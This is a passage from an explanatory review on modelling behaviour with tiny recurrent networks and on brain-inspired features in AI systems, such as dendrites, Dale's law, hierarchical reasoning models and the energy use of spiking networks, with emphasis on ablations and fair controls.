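Researchers can sidestep some of these problems by modelling choices instead of neurons. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) did this with networks of one to four units whose activity feeds back into the network. The tasks involved learning from rewards, as when an animal repeatedly chooses between options and finds out which gives more reward. A classical model assumes a learning rule in advance, such as moving an estimate of each option's value a fixed fraction of the way towards each new reward. A tiny network instead learns its rule from the choices.

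According to Mattar (2025), the tiny networks predicted the choices of individual animals and people better than dozens of classical models across six tasks, and networks with two to four units often did best. UC San Diego's *How do we reach decisions?* reports that the tiny networks also matched larger networks on laboratory tasks, and that they outperformed classical models because they could capture suboptimal choices. Because the networks are small, the researchers could plot how a network's state moved after each choice and reward, and read the strategy from the plot.

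The number of units estimates how many quantities an individual keeps track of during the task, not how many neurons do the tracking, and the units need not correspond to anything in the brain. The result therefore supports using small models to describe behaviour in simple tasks, but not to describe the circuits that produce it.

In The Transmitter's *Not playing around*, the neuroscientist Marcus Ghosh argues that toy models of this size may be all that neuroscience needs. Many experiments reduce behaviour to a choice between two levers or a response to a flash of light, and networks of one to four neurons can solve many such tasks. Tiny models are also good for testing methods, since researchers can work out the right answer independently. In one of his examples, researchers used a network with a single hidden neuron to show that silencing one component at a time gives a misleading picture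 of how a network works. If either of two connections can carry a signal, cutting either one alone has no effect, so both look unimportant. The researchers proposed silencing components in combination, and later applied the method to a model with 56 billion parameters.

Ghosh contrasts these models with Centaur, a large language model that researchers adapted to predict human choices in psychology experiments. Centaur receives each experiment as text, such as "You see colour1". It has more than 70 billion parameters, which Ghosh estimates is about 1,000 times the number of connections between neurons in a fruit fly's nervous system and 10 million times the number in a roundworm's. He admits that this comparison exaggerates the difference, because neurons also have adjustable thresholds and signalling speeds. Still, flies and worms make decisions and learn from rewards, which are among the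 abilities these experiments test.

He compares Centaur to the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story that is as large as the kingdom it depicts. Whittington and Dorrell cite Centaur to illustrate their claim that the best models of cognition are now often neural networks. The two views are compatible if "best" means most accurate. Centaur can attempt any experiment that a researcher can describe in words, whereas a tiny network has to learn each task separately. But researchers using Centaur to explain how a person made a choice would have to work out how Centaur made it.

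Ghosh accepts that some phenomena appear only in large networks, such as the progression from edges to shapes to objects across the layers of a deep visual network, and that tiny models would struggle with more natural tasks. Stafford's *The 1,000 neuron challenge* describes a competition for models between these two sizes. Its organiser, Nicolas Rougier, asks entrants to build a model brain that solves simple tasks in a maze with only 1,000 neurons, less than 100 seconds of training and ten test attempts.

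## Neural features built into AI systems

Modellers add biological constraints to artificial networks to explain neurons, while engineers sometimes add them to make the networks more accurate, smaller or cheaper to run. The engineers' experiments also test which details matter for computation, because they can remove a feature and measure what the system loses. But a gain is evidence that a biological detail matters only if that detail produced the gain. Brain-inspired systems often receive more tuning, more computation or better training data than competing systems, and any of these can raise a score.

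### Thresholds, receptive fields and pooling

The unit in most AI systems is the rate unit with an added constant that shifts its threshold. It descends from the McCulloch-Pitts neuron, but engineers gave up the all-or-none output because backpropagation requires a slope. They also do not impose Dale's law, so one unit can excite some of its targets and inhibit others. *Sparse connectivity enables efficient information processing in cortex-like artificial neural networks* describes two more differences. Neurons in the cortex connect in loops within and between layers, and fewer than 1% of the pairs whose branches overlap form a synapse, whereas conventional networks usually start with dense connections that run in one direction.

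A second idea in image recognition comes from the visual cortex. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that many neurons in a cat's visual cortex each respond only to a small patch of the scene, called the receptive field. Simple cells respond to an edge at one position, and complex cells respond to the same edge anywhere within a small region. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network that alternated layers modelled on the two cell types, and modern convolutional networks use the same arrangement. Their pooling layers imitate complex cells by summarising the responses of neighbouring units, for example by keeping only the largest.

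Local receptive fields greatly reduce the number of weights a network needs. For an image of 48 × 48 pixels, a layer with one unit per pixel has about 5.3 million weights if every unit sees the whole image, but only 20,736 if each unit sees a 3 × 3 patch. Convolutional networks also use the same nine weights at every position, so each type of feature needs only nine. Local receptive fields were based on the cat's visual cortex, but shared weights were not, since no known mechanism copies synaptic strengths from one part of the cortex to another.

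### Removing one feature at a time

Prasanth and Tivnan (2026), in *BioNIC*, tested newer borrowings alongside these old ones. Their network sorts photographs of faces into seven emotions. After two convolutional layers come four layers with 1,183 units in total, one for each excitatory neuron in a column of mouse visual cortex, and the units can connect only where the mouse's neurons do. Prasanth and Tivnan removed one component at a time and retrained the network three times:

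| Version | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard convolutional network | 60.16 |
| Full BioNIC | 59.77 |
| Without inhibition | 59.65 |
| Without connections inside each layer | 59.17 |
| Without the mouse wiring | 58.76 |
| Without layer normalisation | 50.65 |
| Without convolution | 47.63 |
| Without altered copies of the training images | 36.95 |

The components that came from the mouse data contributed least. According to the paper's text, removing inhibition lowers the score by about half a point, but the scores differ by only 0.12, less than the variation between runs. Layer normalisation, which Prasanth and Tivnan compare to divisive normalisation in the brain, and convolution contributed 9 and 12 points. But both are standard in AI systems, as is adding rotated and cropped copies of the training images.

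BioNIC represents inhibition without inhibitory units, by multiplying each unit's output by a fixed fraction that depends on how many inhibitory connections the matching mouse neuron receives. This could hardly have mattered, because the fraction is the same for every image and a network without it can produce identical outputs by scaling its weights. Real inhibition changes with the activity of other neurons, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether inhibition is useful in image recognition.

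#### Dale's law in a spiking network

Chiang (2026), in *Parallelized Hierarchical Connectome*, reports a larger effect. Chiang built a small spiking network that classifies long recordings, such as heart sounds, brain signals and the movements of worms. It combines several biological features, including Dale's law. Short-term plasticity makes a synapse stronger or weaker depending on its recent use. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens it when the order is reversed. Chiang removed each feature in turn and trained every version five times on six datasets:

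| Feature removed | Average change (points) | Worst dataset | Best dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dale's law | −7.4 | −21.1 | +0.6 |
| Adapting threshold | −2.3 | −5.7 | 0.0 |
| STDP | −0.9 | −7.4 | +3.2 |
| Connections within and back between regions | −0.8 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| Short-term plasticity | −0.2 | −4.2 | +3.6 |

Both kinds of plasticity helped on some datasets and hurt on others. Chiang's text reverses the direction of these effects, but the scores are clear. Many of the differences could be due to chance. For example, the worm dataset has only 36 test recordings per run, so one recording changes the score by 2.8 points.

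The result for Dale's law is harder to dismiss. A network without the rule can still have weights that obey it, so the rule adds nothing to what the network can compute, and any benefit has to come from steering training towards better solutions. The scores on the worm recordings fit this explanation. Without the rule, the standard deviation between training runs rose from 5.8 to 15.2 points, so some runs did much worse than others.

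Tuning may account for part of the gap. Chiang chose the full network's settings from 24 combinations and reused them for every reduced version. The same kind of shared tuning misled modellers comparing connectomes with shuffled wiring. If scores vary between settings with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the full network's best settings are no better than average for a reduced one, the best of 24 settings would beat an average one by about 3.9 points. That would be enough to explain every row of the table except Dale's law. A network without Dale's law might also need a different learning rate, and Chiang did not search for one.

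Even with all its features, the network was not the most accurate on any of the six datasets. Its main advantage is its small size, between 1,312 and 4,891 parameters. The smallest competitor on each dataset has at least 1.1 times as many, and usually several times as many.

#### Starting from a mouse's cortex

Biology can also supply a network's starting point. Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, trained recurrent networks of 312 units on three simple decision tasks. They set some networks' starting weights from how closely pairs of mouse neurons fired together. They also penalised long connections, measuring length either between the neurons' real positions or between points on an artificial grid. These are the accuracies after ten passes through the training data:

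| Starting weights | Positions | Inference task | Perceptual decision | Go/no-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From mouse activity | real | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Same values, shuffled between neurons | real | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Random | real | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Random | grid | 0.62 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The shuffled weights did as well as the correctly placed ones, so the networks did not benefit from the specific pairing of mouse neurons. Accuracy fell when the researchers drew new weights from the same distribution, so the shuffle must have preserved some useful overall structure that the new draw destroyed.

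A plain recurrent network with random weights also stayed at chance on the last two tasks. Recurrent networks in neuroscience routinely learn tasks like these, so ten passes were probably too few for this network. The experiment shows that the mouse data sped up training, but not that a well-trained plain network would do worse.

### Dendrites as an extra layer

Dendrites are the best-known feature of neurons that artificial units leave out. In *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, Chavlis and Poirazi (2024) include them by building a model from units much like the two-layer neuron that Poirazi, Brannon and Mel proposed in 2003. Each dendrite is a point unit, so the model is an ordinary network with two hidden layers and most of its connections missing.

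Sparse connections greatly reduce the number of parameters. Suppose a network has 256 cell bodies with eight dendrites each, and every dendrite samples 16 pixels of a 784-pixel image. Not counting bias terms, the dendrites have 2,048 × 16 = 32,768 input weights, and one link from each dendrite to its cell body adds 2,048, for a total of 34,816. A fully connected network with the same units has about 2.1 million, or 61 times as many.

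On six image datasets, the dendritic networks matched the best fully connected networks while using ten to a thousand times fewer parameters. They were also less prone to overfitting, which means memorising the training images instead of learning general features. The reduction in parameters disappeared when each dendrite received the whole image instead of only part of it.

Chavlis and Poirazi then tested how much of this depended on the tree structure. They built control networks with just as few connections, placed at random instead of in trees. The gap narrowed when these controls sampled the image in the same way as the dendritic networks. The dendritic networks still performed better, so the tree may help. But much of the saving comes from sparse connections, which engineers can use without modeling dendrites.

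Later comparisons have kept sparse networks as the control. In *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology* (2026), dendritic and conventional networks were both limited to about 1.4 million parameters. Larger sparse conventional networks remained competitive, and the paper concludes that networks of point units can be useful compact replacements. However, the conventional networks had an advantage because they started from pretrained weights. *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination* (2026) uses a separate control for each rival explanation. A linear classifier tests whether the task needs a nonlinear network, and the other controls are ordinary networks matched to the dendritic one in parameter count, depth or sparsity.

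Dendrites may be more useful when a network has to learn many tasks. Training a conventional network on one task can overwrite the weights it needs for another. In *Avoiding Catastrophe*, each unit's dendrites receive a signal that identifies the current task and adjusts how strongly the unit responds. These networks far outperformed a conventional network that had 500,000 more parameters. But the networks with dendrites also allowed only some units to be active at once, so the dendrites may not account for all of the improvement. Makarov and colleagues describe a similar result from 2022, in which dendritic signals altered the response of model neurons. The network learned new tasks by changing only the feedback connections that carried those signals.

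Brains may also need dendrites for reasons that do not apply to computers. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* points out that dendrites give a neuron a large surface, so it can fit many synapses into a small space. Wiring also takes up room in a brain, whereas a processor reads an artificial network's connections from memory. A feature that evolved to save wiring might therefore save nothing on an ordinary chip.

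The review *Local processors* draws a parallel between dendrites and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which place an adjustable curve on each connection instead of one fixed curve on each unit. However, these networks take their name and design from a mathematical theorem, so their success does not test whether dendrites matter for computation.

### Many simple units or fewer complex ones

Dendritic networks make each unit more complex, which uses parameters that could have gone into more units. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, studied how to divide a fixed number of parameters. They built networks from ELM neurons, the compact surrogates that imitate a detailed pyramidal cell. An ELM neuron's complexity is easy to adjust by changing its number of memory units. The total budget is

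P = N(k_e + k_c)

where N is the number of neurons, k_e is the number of parameters inside each neuron and k_c is the number for its incoming connections.

The networks learned two tasks. One was to add two spoken digits, coded as spikes in 700 channels. The other was to predict the next character in text from Wikipedia. With no limit on parameters, accuracy improved when the researchers added neurons, memory units or connections. With the number of parameters fixed, the best networks had neurons of intermediate complexity. Networks of very simple neurons did poorly, and so did networks with only a few very complex ones.

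On the Wikipedia task, quadrupling the parameter budget moved the best design from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each, which doubled both the number of neurons and the parameters per neuron. An intermediate design was also best when the researchers measured the budget in computing time or arithmetic operations instead of parameters.

#### Why the best neuron is neither simple nor very complex

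Spieler and colleagues explain the trade-off by treating each neuron as a noisy channel. A neuron with more internal parameters computes its signal more accurately, which reduces the noise. Additional neurons carry additional signals, but these overlap more and more with what the others already carry. The amount of useful information in the layer is

½ Σ log₂(1 + s·i^(−β))

The sum is over neurons i = 1 to N. The signal-to-noise ratio s rises with k_e up to a limit, and β measures how quickly additional neurons become redundant.

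A small example shows where the optimum comes from. Let β be 1, let s be k_e/10, and let each neuron spend 10 parameters on connections. With 1,200 parameters, ten neurons have 120 each, so k_e is 110 and s is 11. The table gives the information in bits:

| Neurons | Budget of 1,200 | Budget of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.7 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 17.7 |
| 20 | 7.8 | 19.9 |
| 60 | 3.0 | 14.8 |

The best choice is about ten neurons with the smaller budget and about 20 with the larger one, where each neuron also has roughly twice as many parameters. This resembles the result from the Wikipedia task, though the numbers here are only illustrative.

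After Spieler and colleagues fitted the formula's constants, its predictions correlated with the measured results at 0.98. It also reproduced how the optimum moves. For instance, when neurons could combine their inputs only in simpler ways, the best networks had more neurons, each of them simpler. The formula ignores recurrence and training, so its success does not show that noise is the whole explanation.

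Spieler and colleagues conclude that the simple unit is not obviously the best default for AI. Their evidence is strong within their own family of networks, but every neuron they compared was an ELM neuron, so it does not show that an ELM network would beat a well-tuned conventional system of the same size. They also used one training procedure, which probably suited some designs better than others. The best number of memory units, 15 to 25, is close to the 20 or so that imitate a cortical neuron, but this may be a coincidence because the optimum depends on the budget. They found a similar trade-off between the number and size of attention heads in transformers, the networks behind most language models. Intermediate complexity may therefore be a general rule for dividing resources rather than something specific to neurons.

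### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a network inspired by the brain's levels of processing, which work at different speeds. The model, from the Singapore company Sapient, has a slow module meant for planning and a fast one meant for detail. With only 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training tasks, it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

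ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then investigated this score in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The model scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which ARC Prize called impressive for its size, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The team then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and left the rest of the system unchanged. The transformer came within about five points of the original. It had not been tuned, and HRM used more computation, so the hierarchy's true contribution may be even smaller.

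An outer loop, which feeds the model's answer back in for revision, mattered much more than the hierarchy that the paper had presented as its main idea. Allowing one revision during training raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Training with revisions also improved the model's first answer by more than 15 points. The model also depended on seeing many altered versions of each puzzle. ARC Prize compared the loop to the Universal Transformer, an earlier AI design, but feedback is common in the cortex too.

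Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau went further in *Less is More* (2025). She objected that the HRM paper had no ablation table, so readers could not tell which part helped. Her Tiny Recursive Model replaces the two modules with one small network that it applies repeatedly. It keeps two stored variables, but she explains them without reference to the brain. One holds the current answer and the other holds intermediate reasoning. According to ARC Prize, the model has about 7 million parameters and scores about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It beat HRM with about a quarter of the parameters and no hierarchy.

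The smaller model's score also has several sources. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that 10.75 points came from making 1,000 attempts at each puzzle and taking a vote. The model also needs a label identifying the puzzle, and its accuracy fell to zero when the label was wrong. HRM uses the same kind of label, so neither model can attempt a puzzle that was not in its training.

Later work has not entirely settled whether the hierarchy helps. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that HRM needs recurrence, but that the hierarchy did not clearly help on Sudoku. Information about the solution sits mostly in the slow module, so a network can divide labour between modules without clearly improving its score. *Mela* (2026) brings back a brain-inspired hierarchy because of concerns that the Tiny Recursive Model does not scale well. A hierarchy with no clear benefit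 at 27 million parameters could conceivably help a larger model, but showing this would require comparing that model with one that has no hierarchy.

### Energy use of spiking networks

Supporters of spiking networks often argue that they use less energy. A conventional unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, while a spike is either present or absent, so a spiking unit only has to add the weights of the inputs that spiked. *STEP* (2025), a platform for comparing spiking transformers, assumes that a multiplication and an addition together use 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and that an addition alone uses 0.9. If a spiking network runs for four time steps and each unit spikes in 10% of them, each connection needs 0.4 additions on average. These use 0.36 picojoules, about a thirteenth of what a conventional connection uses.

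Many published energy savings are calculated from spike counts. *LongSpike* (2026) finds that the units in a network for long sequences spike in about 6.5% of time steps, and estimates the network's energy use from that rate. The paper calls the estimate a theoretical proxy because the real figure depends on the hardware.

The calculation leaves out the energy used to move data. According to *Energy efficiency analysis of Spiking Neural Networks for space applications* (2025), data movement can account for 90% of the energy when a conventional network runs on an ordinary processor. In a spiking network, the chip must also store and update each neuron's voltage at every step. In the example, a 32-bit voltage over four steps means 128 bits of memory traffic per unit, or about 400 picojoules at STEP's figure of 3.12 picojoules per bit. A conventional unit that rounds its output to 4 bits needs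 about 12 picojoules.

Engineers already save energy by rounding numbers to a few bits, which is called quantisation. A quantised network is also the fairest control for a spiking network. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (2024) pairs each spiking network that codes values as spike counts with a nearly equivalent quantised one. Over seven time steps, a neuron can spike zero to seven times, and these eight possible counts fit into one 3-bit number. The quantised network therefore sends one small number instead of up to seven spikes. *The Enduring Dominance of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, in this comparison, spiking networks used less energy only under strict conditions, such as spike rates below 6.4% and 5 to 10 time steps. *STEP* reached a similar conclusion for transformers, where the spiking version used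 slightly less energy for arithmetic but more in total once memory was included.

*Sustainable AI* (2025) adds that engineers have optimised conventional networks to reuse data already close to the processor, and that a fair comparison should use those versions. By contrast, *Spike-Aware Gradient-Based Mixed-Precision Quantization of Spiking Neural Networks for Vision Applications* (2026) simulated spiking and conventional versions of two image classifiers, each on a chip designed for its type of network. The spiking versions used 2.6 to 2.7 times less energy with 16 time steps, and 4.3 to 4.5 times less with four. Hardware built for sparse spikes could therefore make spiking networks worthwhile, although these figures also come from a simulation, not a physical chip.

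Chiang measured a spiking network on a microcontroller, the kind of chip that runs small battery-powered devices. Classifying one heart recording used 1.85 millijoules, and one worm recording used about 326. The board drew a steady 9.37 milliwatts, and the meter could not separate the network's additional current from noise, so the energy figures are that power multiplied by the running time. They show that the network can run on a coin battery, but not that its spikes save energy. Chiang did not measure the energy of any other network on the same board. None of the five conventional models Chiang checked would fit into the board's memory for all six datasets, so the spiking network's small number of parameters was the clearer practical advantage.

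### What counts as a fair control

In *Rethinking Intelligence*, Weifeng Liu (2026) compared a brain-inspired network, LuminaNet, with weakened competitors. LuminaNet grows during training by splitting, enlarging and connecting groups of units, somewhat as a developing brain does. It classified small photographs more accurately than the older networks LeNet-5 and AlexNet. However, to compare the designs without "training tricks", Liu had removed the schedules that adjust the competitors' learning rates during training. Most competitors did substantially worse without them, and two could not train stably until Liu changed their learning rate. Even so, several beat LuminaNet, whose best version scored 74.0% with 1.86 million parameters. DenseNet, a convolutional network, scored 90.1% with 0.77 million.

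Liu also deleted connections from the trained network, and accuracy fell to about 30%. As with deleting a channel from a tuned neuron model, this drop does not show that the connections were necessary. To test that, Liu would have had to train another network without them from the start.

In a convincing test, researchers therefore try as many settings for the control as for the new system, train each version from scratch, and repeat the training enough times to measure chance variation. The control should also match the new system in anything else that could explain a gain, such as the number of parameters, the amount of computation or sparse connections. An untuned control is still informative if it performs almost as well as the new system, as ARC Prize's transformer did, because tuning could only have helped it. If an untuned control does much worse, the cause could be either the missing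 feature or the lack of tuning.

### What does not carry over

Features borrowed from the brain can make some solutions easier to find, as Dale's law may have done in Chiang's network, and can make networks more efficient on suitable hardware. But they reproduce much less of how a brain changes over time. Chiang's STDP rule, for example, operated during training, while the network's weights stayed fixed in the microcontroller tests. Weifeng Liu describes this as a general difference, since most artificial networks search for one good set of parameters within a fixed design, whereas a brain remains plastic throughout life and on many timescales.

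Most borrowed features also leave out slow chemical states. Short-term plasticity depends on a synapse's own recent activity, but norepinephrine or dopamine can alter thousands of synapses at once. *Avoiding Catastrophe* uses a task signal that is partly similar, because it changes how every unit responds without changing the weights. However, the researchers supplied that signal, whereas an animal's own neurons release neuromodulators in response to what is happening to the animal.

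Engineers cannot add a body as another type of unit. BioNIC classifies existing photographs, whereas an animal's movements determine what it sees next. A network can control a robot or a simulated body, as the fly models do, but then the body and its connections to the network also need controls.
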